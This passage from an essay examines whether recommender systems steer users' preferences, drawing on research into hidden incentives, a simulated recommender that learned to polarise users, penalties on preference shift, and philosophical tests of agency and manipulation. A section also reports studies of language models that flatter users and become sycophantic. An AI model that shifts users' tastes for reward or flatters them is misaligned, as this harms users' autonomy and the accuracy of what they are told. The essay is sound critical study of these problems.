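Making the recommender myopic seems simpler. A myopic system can still change people's tastes, as in the models of drifting interests described earlier, but its training does not reward it for doing so. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether myopic systems stay myopic when a second process selects among many of them.

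"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" distinguishes between an incentive that is present and one that a system can learn to follow. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if the learner would pick up that behaviour with enough training, and hidden if no amount of training would lead it to. Myopic training is supposed to keep the incentive to change users hidden.

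In one test, a learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on both its present choice and its previous one.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds half a point now and subtracts a full point on the next turn. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0. Cooperating is like showing the polarising post because it gives up something now for a larger gain later. A properly myopic learner should defect because it ignores that later gain.

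Ordinary myopic learners almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each learner still adjusted only to its immediate rewards, but the selection step compared rewards at the end of an interval. By then, a steady cooperator was scoring 0 and a steady defector −0.5, so copies of cooperators replaced defectors.

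Another learner failed the test without any selection. It used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, with the weight on future rewards set to zero. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its last choice, so it mostly tried cooperating just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. Setting the weight to zero therefore does not guarantee myopic behaviour.

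Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing one type of user an article at the top of the page always increased that type's interest in the article's topic, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Selection made the system's predictions improve faster, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Above 60% accuracy, systems that had gone through selection caused more change than equally accurate systems that had not, but below 60% they caused less.

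Krueger and colleagues tested rotating learners through different copies of the environment as a remedy, so that any sacrifice one learner made would benefit another. This mostly worked in the simple tests but not in the news recommender.

Companies also carry out an outer selection when they keep whichever version of a feed does best in an experiment. If one of two myopic rankers overrates polarising posts through an accident of training, and staff compare total clicks over both posts in the example, that ranker wins by 1.1 to 1.0. Neither ranker planned anything, and the staff need not know why one won. But Krueger and colleagues found more failures with larger populations and more frequent selection, so a company that compares a few versions every month probably applies much weaker pressure than their algorithm. Clicks that arrive in the third week also can't affect which version wins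 a two-week experiment.

### A recommender that learned to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested whether a reinforcement learner would learn to act on such an incentive. Their simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one of five users, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The user with strong left-wing views begins with click probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the three sources. The recommender's only inputs are how many posts it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked on.

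Seeing opposing posts also polarises the users. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts rises on average, up to a maximum of 0.75. Right-wing users react to left-wing posts in the same way. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research by Christopher Bail and others, who found that seeing opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. They describe their rule as greatly simplified.

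Suppose each right-wing post multiplies the strongly left-wing user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts by 1.1. Showing her one instead of a left-wing post loses 0.3 expected clicks, because she clicks on it with probability 0.1 rather than 0.4. But it raises her probability of clicking on each later left-wing post from 0.4 to 0.44, so eight of those posts more than make up for the loss. Polarising her therefore increases total clicks if it happens near the beginning of the 30 recommendations, but not near the end.

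The Q-learning system learned this pattern. With left-wing users, it spent most of the first quarter showing centrist and left-wing posts, which revealed their leanings. In the second quarter, it mainly showed right-wing posts, although they seldom clicked on them, and after that it mostly showed left-wing posts. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly showed centrist posts to centrists, who did not react to polarising ones. It also used the three-stage strategy on new users whose preferences it had not met in training.

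Kasirzadeh and Evans found that the polarising strategy collected little more reward than a simple baseline, which picked sources at random for the first ten recommendations and then kept to whichever source had done best. The baseline made only a few polarising recommendations, all by chance. The learner still arrived at the polarising strategy every time they retrained it.

The simulation uses a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the highest-scoring policy. Industrial systems mostly use a version built on deep neural networks, which may learn a harmless policy even when a harmful one would score higher. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which policies the reward favours than about what a commercial recommender would learn.

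The learned strategy looks more like control of people's opinions than ordinary ranking does. It detects a user's leaning from her clicks and pushes her preferences in the direction that brings more clicks. But the simulation can't show whether the system would pass the disturbance test for her opinion, because only recommendations change the simulated users' preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans leave outside influences to future work.

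### Estimating changes in taste before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell et al., 2022) proposes a way for a company to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. The company collects records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. It trains a model on those records to infer each user's preferences and predict how they will change, then runs the new recommender on users simulated by the model. Preferences can't be observed directly, so the method has to assume a rule that links them to choices.

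Carroll and colleagues compare the resulting preferences with two standards that they treat as safe: the user's preferences at the start, and her "natural preferences", meaning those she would have developed if the recommender had chosen items at random. They ask how much she would have valued the items she chose if she had held the safe preferences. Suppose a feed turns a keen cook into a keen follower of politics. If she now values a political post at 0.9 but would have valued it at 0.2 with her old tastes, an engagement measure scores the post at 0.9, while the measure based on her starting preferences scores it at 0.2.

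The method was tested on simulated users who began with similar tastes. These users chose less randomly when their preferences were in certain regions, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting their preferences into those regions. The penalised system in the last row of the table received equal credit for all three measures.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences (engagement) | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences |
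|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Reinforcement learning got 31% more engagement than the myopic system, but it changed people's tastes so much that the items they chose had slightly negative value by their original tastes. The myopic system shifted tastes in the same direction, though less. The penalty kept people much closer to both safe standards. Carroll and colleagues say that it reduced engagement only slightly, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, a drop of about 30% that left it below the myopic system's level and might matter to a company that earns money from users' attention.

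These results assume full knowledge of how the simulated users change. When Carroll and colleagues trained and assessed recommenders using only their learned model of the users, the penalised system still scored higher than the unpenalised one. But the unpenalised system's estimated combined score was 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, so the estimate considerably understated the damage. They also say that they chose a setting where a reinforcement learner would act on its incentive to shift preferences, which it would not do in every real setting.

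### Changes that people want

Neither safe standard takes into account what the user thinks of the change. Someone who joins a music service to learn to enjoy jazz wants it to change her taste, but a measure based on her starting preferences penalizes the service if it succeeds. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, therefore argue that causal analysis alone can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that the system also has to know people's meta-preferences, which are their preferences about their own preferences.

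A person can like a film and wish she didn't. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. People also care about how their preferences change. They may be happy to acquire a taste by learning about something, but object if a company gives them the same taste without their permission.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell people how an item is likely to affect them and ask before showing it, somewhat like a film rating. They concede that this would not end manipulation, because a system might first change users' meta-preferences and then get their consent to other changes. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how hard it would be to change them.

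*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats the wish for limited influence as a meta-preference and turns it into a budget. It compares how a user's preferences develop under a system with how they would develop under a baseline, and limits both the total difference and the change at any single step. The limit on single steps prevents a system from using the whole budget in a day, and the limit on the total prevents it from moving someone a long way in small steps. The measured influence still depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were an ordinary engagement feed, a system with the same effects would use none of its budget.

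People can also protect their own preferences. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which users sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose, to prevent large changes in what they like. Even a little resistance can remove the reward for changing someone. In the two-post example, suppose the user reads a polarising post only a fraction q of the time and is unaffected when she ignores it. Showing one first then brings an average of 0.3q clicks on the first post and 0.5 + 0.3q on the second, or 0.5 + 0.6q in total. This exceeds the neutral post's 1.0 only if q is above five sixths, so the planner gets fewer clicks by showing a polarising post first to a user who ignores more than one in six.

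### Language models trained on approval

Developers use people's judgments to train both feeds and language models. Krueger and colleagues noted in 2020 that any training on human feedback can raise the same problem, since a system can score better by making people's preferences easier to satisfy.

Recent research has concentrated on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. Sycophantic answers also increased users' trust in the models. The paper warns of a feedback loop in which people rate flattering answers highly, developers optimise models for users' immediate preferences, and later models can become more flattering.

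This loop differs from the one Russell described. If training counts only the rating of the present answer, it rewards the model for pleasing the user as she is, not for making her fonder of flattery or more dependent on it. Growing dependence would then be a side effect, like the drift that a myopic feed can cause. But if developers also rewarded return visits, and dependent users returned more often, making users dependent would become a way to raise the model's score. Selection could also favor models that make users dependent if a company kept whichever version people used most over several months.

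Another experiment shows that a seemingly harmless reward can cause undesirable behaviour. According to *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), tuning models to sound warmer increased wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11 points on questions where the user stated a belief. The models became more sycophantic even though they were tuned for warmth rather than users' approval, so sycophancy alone is weak evidence that a developer trained a model on approval.

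### From incentives to real platforms

Companies have used reinforcement learning in recommenders. Carroll and colleagues credit work led by YouTube, Meta and others with significant performance gains in real systems. Kasirzadeh and Evans write that Facebook has begun to build such systems into its platform. They cite company papers from 2018 and 2020, one on a general reinforcement learning system and one on how often to deliver what the company calls products. These reports concern earlier systems and don't show that reinforcement learning raised engagement by changing anyone's tastes.

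Better retention can have other causes. People may return because the feed has become better at finding posts they already liked, or because notifications arrive at more convenient times. A long-term objective can even make a system more restrained, as it did with Pinterest's notifications. The period over which reward is counted also matters. If it ends with each session, the system gets no reward for a change of taste that increases engagement the next month.

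A system may not learn to change its users even if doing so would increase its reward, because the effect of one post on clicks weeks later is small and hard to separate from everything else in a person's life. Suppose a kind of post raises the probability of a later click from 0.50 to 0.51. By a standard calculation, an experimenter would need about 39,000 observations in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a large sample for a university study, but not for a platform with hundreds of millions of users. A system at that scale could therefore learn small effects, though choosing among millions of posts is a far harder problem than comparing two groups.

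The simulations can't settle how large such effects are, because the researchers wrote the rules by which the simulated users change. Krueger and colleagues made interest rise with exposure, Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing posts polarising, and Carroll and colleagues made some tastes more profitable than others. The experiments show that, under those rules, training can find and use opportunities to gain reward by changing users, but they don't estimate how often such opportunities arise with real people.

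It is also hard to tell from a platform's records whether a system has changed anyone. Ashton and Franklin point out that a system that keeps learning from its users may have learned their tastes, their tastes may have changed, or the system may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Suppose a user's click rate on political posts rises from 20% to 60% as the feed shows her more of them. The feed may have learned which political writers she already liked, or it may have made her like them.

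An experiment could tell the two apart. The company would withhold political posts from a random half of such users for several months, then show both groups the same selection of posts. If the users already had the taste, both groups would click on political posts about equally often. If the feed had created it, the group that had seen more political posts would click on them more often.

A direct test of Russell's hypothesis would compare a ranker trained on immediate reactions with one trained on long-term engagement. The company would assign users to one or the other at random, then give everyone the same varied feed for a while and measure how predictable their choices had become. If users of the long-term ranker had become more predictable, and this accounted for its extra engagement, that would be strong evidence that the training had rewarded the change. Researchers could study X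 using a setting available to every user, but for this comparison the company would have to supply both rankers.

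## Whether a recommender counts as an agent

Machine-learning researchers routinely call recommenders agents, as Everitt and colleagues did in their work on incentives. Philosophers tend to use the word more sparingly. In *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report on a symposium about agency in philosophy and AI, Facal (2026) notes that AI researchers often describe agents without assuming that they have experiences or can be morally responsible.

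The choice of word affects the dispute about control because Dennett's account and the intention account both reserve control for agents.

### Goals that depend on the user

Burr and colleagues argue that recommenders count as agents. They define an intelligent software agent as a program that has a model of its environment, uses the model to choose actions that achieve its goals, and gathers information to update the model. A recommender's environment includes the user, and the recommender's reward depends on what the user does.

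They describe its choices with a standard formula from decision theory:

expected utility of an action = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

The program picks the action with the highest total. If a click is worth 1 and anything else 0, the expected utility of showing a post is the probability of a click. A feed that ranks the posts most likely to be clicked first therefore maximises expected utility in this sense, and X's weighted sum does the same but counts more kinds of reaction.

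Burr and colleagues then sort the ways such a program can steer a user:

| Kind of steering | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coercion | Removes some of her options or attaches conditions to them | A promotional video that she can't skip |
| Deception | Gives her a false idea of what she will get | Clickbait |
| Trading | Offers her something she values in return for what the program is rewarded for | An article she wants to read, in return for a click |
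| Nudging | Exploits her biases and mental shortcuts without misrepresenting the options | Social pressure to share a news item |

In trading, the program estimates what the user values, but only as a means to its own reward. Nudging uses the user's biases, which can work for or against her. A fitness app, for example, may use them to get her to exercise. Some cases are hard to classify. Burr and colleagues mention a German antitrust case against Facebook, which raised the question of whether fear of social isolation coerces people into accepting a platform's terms.

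The list includes actions by people as well as by the ranker. Staff decide that a video can't be skipped, and a publisher writes the misleading headline, which the ranker promotes because people click on it. The four categories therefore describe what a whole platform does to its users better than they describe what its software does alone.

### A profile of agency

Crook rates a recommender on eight dimensions of agency instead of deciding whether it is an agent. He derives the dimensions from properties that philosophers, biologists, psychologists, social scientists and AI researchers have associated with agency. The recommender he rates is the video recommender described earlier, which engineers train by reinforcement learning to increase watch time.

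| Dimension | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | High | Training fits all its actions to one objective |
| Structural coherence | High | Training adjusts all parts of the network together |
| Learning | Fairly high | It learns complex preferences, but needs far more data than an animal |
| Flexibility | Moderate to high | It adapts to each user, but can't invent new kinds of action |
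| Autonomy | Low to moderate | It runs without supervision, but acts only when prompted |
| Temporal coherence | Low to moderate | It can plan a sequence, but has no lasting memory of its own |
| Reflexivity | Very low | It can't reflect on its goals |
| Embodiment | Very low | It has no body to move or maintain |

Crook plots this profile on a chart beside those of a bacterium, a human being and an industrial robot. He calls the chart "purely illustrative" because the values are rough estimates, so it can't support a claim that a recommender has more agency than, for example, a bacterium. The ratings also depend on which recommender he chose as his example. A ranker like the one X uses predicts only immediate reactions and doesn't plan sequences, so it would presumably rate lower on temporal coherence.

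He uses the profile to explain why recommenders might harm people. He defines system A as adversarial towards B if A behaves as if it were maximising a measure whose value depends on B acting against her own higher-order goals. Higher-order goals are aims that a person adopts on reflection, such as looking after her health. Suppose a viewer has resolved to stop watching after half an hour. Watch time goes up if she breaks her resolution, so a system that maximises watch time is adversarial towards her, but not towards someone who is content to watch all evening.

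Because of the words "as if", a system can be adversarial without representing the viewer's goals and without its makers intending to frustrate them. That makes the definition easy to apply, but it also makes being adversarial weak evidence of agency. A slot machine with fixed odds could count as adversarial if the odds happened to keep people gambling longer than they wanted.

Crook thinks the harm also arises because people don't recognise recommenders as agents and so are less careful with them. People usually recognise an agent by its body and self-started movement. He admits that this is the most contentious step in his explanation. In the studies he cites, people responded differently to a system depending on how researchers described it, which is only suggestive evidence for his claim.

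### Predicting a feed by its goal

Dennett's test of agency, set out in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), is whether it helps to treat something as having goals. An observer assumes that the thing has a certain goal and certain information, works out what it would rationally do, and checks whether it does that. For example, someone who has never seen a feed's code can predict that it will show gardening posts to a gardener and match reports to a football fan, just by assuming that it picks whatever each user is most likely to react to.

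A feed does better than a thermostat on Bennett's stricter test, which the thermostat fails because one simple mechanism explains everything it does. An engineer can run the feed's ranker and read its scores, but the calculation is far too large to show what the feed's choices have in common. The assumed goal explains all of those choices in one sentence.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a number. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, and it can tell which side the cheese is on. The calculation has three steps:

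1. Suppose that the mouse's goal is to get the cheese. Describe how it would behave at every level of success, from never getting the cheese to always getting it, assuming as little else about it as possible.
2. Find the level that best predicts what the mouse actually does. The accuracy of the prediction is the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each move.
3. Subtract the accuracy of a random guess, which is ln 0.5 = −0.69.

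If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its accuracy is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

The mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because it is equally unlikely to do so by chance.

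The same calculation can separate a feed's aims from its side effects. Suppose a feed repeatedly chooses between two posts and picks the more engaging one 95% of the time. Its goal-directedness towards engagement is 0.49. If one post in each pair would also move the user's opinions further to the right, and the feed picks that post 55% of the time, its goal-directedness towards moving her to the right is only 0.005. Over many choices the feed could still move her opinions, but assuming it has that goal would hardly help predict what it shows.

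MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring goal-directedness without a fixed hypothesis about the goal when, for instance, someone suspects that a recommender is trying to influence preferences but doesn't know in which direction. The method then searches for the goal that best predicts the system's choices. They also prove that if a system's choices can affect a later outcome only through some intermediate variable, the system is at least as goal-directed towards that variable as towards the outcome. This bears on Russell's worry because if posts could affect next month's engagement only by changing a user's tastes, a feed that aimed at that engagement would appear to aim at her tastes as well. In practice posts also affect which accounts she follows, so the condition probably doesn't hold exactly.

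Computing the measure requires trying different policies in the system's environment, which for a feed means experimenting on users, so outsiders can't compute it from records alone. The measure also gives lower scores for achieving easier goals. In a simulated grid world, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when the target grew from one square to four. If a bored user would scroll through almost anything, her long sessions are weak evidence that the feed aims to prolong them.

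Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores aren't objective because they measure only how well a formal model fits a system. One difficulty is deciding how specifically to describe the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or relief from hunger. A feed's choices might likewise fit the goal of maximising clicks, watch time or advertising revenue. Burr and colleagues point out that the technical literature often conflates maximising clicks with maximising relevance to the user.

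Another difficulty is that the measure assumes the rest of the world doesn't respond strategically. Rajcic and Søgaard show how the calculation becomes unmanageable when two mice each base their moves on what the other might do. A recommender is in a similar position when a user avoids clicking on gossip because she doesn't want to be shown more of it.

These objections make it hard to read a single score as the amount of agency in a system. MacDermott and colleagues already accept that the score depends heavily on the chosen variables, and they treat it as a measure of evidence. Comparing two possible goals can still be informative when they would lead the system to recommend different posts, as in the example of engagement and opinion.

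### Adapting when the world changes

A system can accidentally behave as though it had a goal. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that is exactly the right size to block a pipe. No other rock would reduce the flow more, but this rock wouldn't change size if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently.

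Their mouse stands on ice between two squares. It moves the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. An experimenter now moves the cheese to the left 90% of the time and gives the mouse enough trials to find out. The chances are reversed, so a mouse that wants the cheese will start to choose left. If it keeps going right, getting the cheese wasn't its reason for going there.

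A further step separates what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The experimenter makes the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it stands. If the mouse then stops caring how slippery the ice is, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on where one draws its boundary. If someone rewired a heater to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still turn the heater on when the room was cold, so by this test the thermostat isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, while the finished policy generally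 isn't, because it no longer changes.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the test also depends on how a researcher draws the causal model, since the same situation can contain an agent in one model and none in another. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. Their test can identify accidental success, which may not be apparent from past behaviour alone.

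Kenton and colleagues also apply it to the remedy that Everitt and colleagues proposed, in which a recommender is rewarded based on a model's predictions of clicks. If the model learned from past users, a change in how people react to posts would change its predictions and hence the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on people's opinions. That conclusion seems premature, because a myopic ranker's forecasts would also change if people reacted differently, even though its training doesn't reward it for influencing them. A policy change that exploited the new reaction would be better evidence.

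### When outrage drives users away

The two posts from the first section show how the test applies to a feed. Suppose post A is calm, with a like probability of 0.10 and a reply probability of 0.01, and post B is an outrage post, with a like probability of 0.04 and a reply probability of 0.03. With X's August 2026 weights, 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, A scores 0.10 and B scores 0.17, so B ranks first.

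Now suppose outrage posts begin to drive users away. Users might tire of arguing and stop replying, or they might keep replying but quit the app some weeks later.

| System | Users stop replying to outrage | Users keep replying but later quit |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen ranker | Its policy stays the same, though users' changed histories may alter what it shows them | No change |
| Ranker retrained on immediate reactions | Shows less outrage | No change |
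| Ranker retrained on return visits as well | Shows less outrage | Shows less outrage once the logs reveal the pattern |
| Company with its experiments | Shows less outrage | Shows less outrage if staff measure who stays |

A frozen ranker can respond when a user loses interest, because her recent history is one of its inputs, but only in ways it learned before she lost interest. Retraining would also change how it uses that history. If the reply probability for outrage posts falls to 0.01, B's score falls to 0.07 and A ranks first.

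In the second case, retraining on immediate reactions makes no difference. People still reply to outrage posts, so the forecast of 0.03 is still accurate. The retrained ranker passes the test for changes in replies but fails it for changes in loyalty.

The company is better placed to notice the problem, but it may miss it too. Suppose that weekly engagement per user is proportional to the two scores, that a feed with outrage first keeps 90% of its users from one week to the next, and that a calmer feed keeps 95%. Over the long run, the calmer feed produces more total engagement (0.10 / 0.05 = 2.0, compared with 0.17 / 0.10 = 1.7). But its running total doesn't overtake the other feed's until week 35, so the outrage-first feed would score higher in a two-week experiment judged by total engagement. Staff who also counted the remaining users could detect the problem much sooner. They can also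 act on reasons that aren't in any metric, as X's team did when it boosted posts from mutual followers partly because of how reply sections felt.

The answers differ because each system adapts only to consequences that reach the data or people that shape its policy. The systems also differ on the further step in the test. If engagement stopped bringing in advertising revenue, retraining would still fit the ranker to clicks and replies, and the sorting code would still put the highest scores first. But a company that wanted engagement only for the revenue would change the weights or the whole system.

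### Learning from later effects

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin (2022) argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents and those trained by supervised learning are not. Both kinds meet the philosopher Fred Dretske's criteria for agency, because they learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But reinforcement learning also takes account of how an output changes later inputs, so it can produce a system that uses those effects to do well over a series of interactions. Supervised learning only improves the response to each input.

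In a later article, Butlin (2023) argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He argues that those that use a model of their environment to search through possible futures can also act for reasons.

Butlin's line runs across the one that Kenton and colleagues draw:

| System | Behaviour fits a goal | Policy adapts to new effects | Training rewards later effects |
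|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen ranker trained to forecast reactions, with sorting | Yes, immediate engagement | No | No |
| The same ranker with retraining | Yes, immediate engagement | Yes, if the change shows in logged reactions | No |
| Frozen recommender trained by reinforcement learning | Yes, engagement over a longer period | No | Yes |

Kenton and colleagues count the middle system as an agent but not the last one, while Butlin counts the last one but not the middle one. They disagree because Kenton and colleagues' test concerns what would happen if the world changed, while Butlin's concerns what training has already produced.

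Some philosophers avoid drawing a line between agents and non-agents. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, compares systems on several dimensions and argues that this is more informative than the alternatives. Crook also compares systems this way but chooses different dimensions. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) likewise recommends thinking in terms of dimensions instead of looking for a single definition. However, describing a system on several dimensions doesn't settle a yes-or-no question, such as whether a recommender is the kind of thing that can control someone on Dennett's account.

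*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) does offer a single essential property of agency, the ability to model what would happen if one acted differently. A ranker has a limited version of it. It forecasts a user's reaction to each of about 1,700 posts, most of which she will never see. But the forecasts cover only her first reaction, and they are based on records of what earlier users happened to see, so they may be wrong about posts unlike any the recommender has shown.

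### Objections

Sceptics are right that a ranker by itself only predicts clicks and that predicting isn't acting, and Butlin's argument supports this. But a feed also contains code that puts the posts with the highest predictions first. Kenton and colleagues analyse a similar arrangement in reinforcement learning, in which a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses those estimates to choose what to do. Considered separately, the critic aims only to estimate accurately and the actor only to follow the estimates, so neither seems to be trying to influence the world. Together they select actions for the reward those actions bring. A ranker and its sorting code also select posts for the reactions they are expected to get, though a myopic pair considers only the next step.

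Another objection is that a recommender's goal belongs to its designers. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) denies that current AI systems are genuine agents, partly because they work within objectives that people have programmed. Burr and colleagues agree that designers choose the program's utility function and keep it fixed, yet still call the program an agent. Something can pursue a goal that someone else chose, as a salesperson does when her manager sets her a target, although she can reject the target and a recommender can't. The objection is therefore good evidence against autonomy, in the sense of choosing one's own ends, but not against goal-directedness. The designers may also fail to get what they wanted because, as Crook notes, the objective they write down can differ from the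 one they had in mind.

A feed does nothing until someone opens the app, which is why Crook rates its autonomy as low to moderate. This matters if agency requires initiative, but the tests by Kenton, MacDermott and their colleagues don't require it. A chess program that waits for its opponent's move still chooses its own moves for their effect on the game. Many platforms also run systems that can send notifications to users who haven't opened the app for days. Those systems still follow a schedule or trigger that engineers wrote, but they run without the user opening the app.

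The claim that a recommender has no model of the user as a person is largely right. Burr and colleagues observe that a system which learns from clicks gets evidence that an item was rewarding enough to click on, but not of why. It can't distinguish curiosity from loneliness unless the two lead to different behaviour. Yet steering someone may require very little knowledge of her. Kasirzadeh and Evans built a simulated recommender that learned to polarise left-wing and right-wing users from only the counts of posts shown and clicked on. If manipulation requires an intention about people's minds, the lack of a model of the user matters more to whether a recommender can manipulate people than to whether it can steer them.

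Finally, calling software an agent doesn't by itself excuse the company that runs it, though some people worry that it does. Saying "the algorithm decided" can hide the staff who chose the weights, but a guard dog is also an agent, and its owner can still be to blame when it bites someone. Burr and colleagues discuss a definition by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders under which recommenders would even be moral agents, but in a "mind-less" sense that needn't include responsibility. Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent only together with the process that created it, which brings its makers into the description.

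### Conclusions that don't depend on the definition

None of these accounts implies that a recommender has reflected on or chosen its purposes. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an article on the Alignment Forum, describes content recommenders as somewhat goal-directed but without any drive to preserve themselves. None of the tests can establish a critic's claim that a feed "wants" its users addicted in the way a drug dealer might.

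Engagement is an aim of a feed rather than an accidental effect, because the system puts posts at the top when it predicts that people will react to them. This is true even if one reserves the word "agent" for humans and animals. But however one defines agency, effects on political opinion are an aim only if the system selects posts for those effects or would change its selection to keep producing them.

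The choice of definition also doesn't change what each system would do in the outrage example. A frozen ranker would keep its old policy, and a ranker retrained on replies would not account for the users who quit. The company's staff, who are agents under every definition, could notice the problem and change the ranker.

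## Whether manipulation needs an intention

On the intention account, control requires someone or something with an intention or goal. Philosophers have examined a similar claim about manipulation in much more detail. It is usually people who are accused of manipulation, but complaints about feeds have led philosophers to ask whether software without intentions can manipulate too. If it can, a feed's lack of a mind is a weaker reason to deny that it controls anyone.

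Whether manipulation needs an intention doesn't settle whether control does, because each can occur without the other. A friend who keeps adjusting his arguments until you agree to go to the cinema may control your decision without manipulating you, if he uses only true statements and good reasons. A manipulator who misjudges his victim may get a result he didn't want, and so fail to control him.

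### Alice, her feed and her friend

Graff builds his discussion around an invented social network called Sharely. One evening Alice opens it and sees photo after photo of her friends at parties and clubs, and she becomes dissatisfied with her own quiet evenings. Then an advertisement for concert tickets appears. She clicks on it, finds a band she vaguely likes, asks her friend Brandon to come and buys two tickets. Sharely's algorithm ordered the posts this way because it has learned that users like Alice tend to click on advertisements for nights out after seeing their friends enjoying one, especially in the evening.

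In a variant of the story, the photos affect Alice in the same way, but the interruption is a message from Brandon inviting her to the concert. He doesn't know what she has been looking at or how she feels. Her decision to go is no more rational than in the original story, yet it would be odd to say that Brandon manipulated her. An account of manipulation should therefore imply that Brandon didn't manipulate Alice, and critics of the platforms want one that still implies that Sharely did.

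### Accounts that require an intention

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, considers the philosopher Robert Noggle's account the most significant recent effort to define manipulation. In Noggle's 1996 version, as Graff summarises it, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions depart from the manipulator's own ideals for them, for example that beliefs should be true and emotions should suit the situation. A man who frightens his sister about a danger he believes is real isn't manipulating her, even if he is wrong. He would be manipulating her if he thought her fear was already excessive and tried to increase it.

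The philosopher Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of steering people too much, too often or towards the wrong ends, and calls the opposite vice isolationism. In her view, manipulative people fail to see others as capable of making their own decisions. She holds that manipulation requires an intent, though the manipulator need not be aware of it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) interprets her as requiring only an intent to achieve some aim, together with recklessness about how it is achieved.

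Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how she makes them. On their account, the influencer must also intend to keep the influence hidden.

Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation can be open. In an example he takes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, a father who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice may see exactly what he is doing, but she still feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk adds that if manipulation had to be hidden, a trick would stop being manipulation if the victim happened to notice it. Yet a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride behaves the same way whether or not the buyer sees through him.

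Carroll and colleagues disagree and think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, an influence that a person knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she doesn't. Janice's case doesn't fit either category well, because she doesn't welcome her father's pressure, but he hasn't taken away her option of going. Secrecy makes manipulation easier, but this example is a good reason not to make it part of the definition.

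### Influence that occurs because it works

The simplest way to define manipulation without intentions is to count any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, but that would make Brandon a manipulator. In their 2024 Cardiff University blog post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson recognise this problem. They describe a man called Daniel, in whom another person sets off a sudden desire to get drunk and relive a former relationship. The desire bypasses his reasoning, but the other person hasn't manipulated him.

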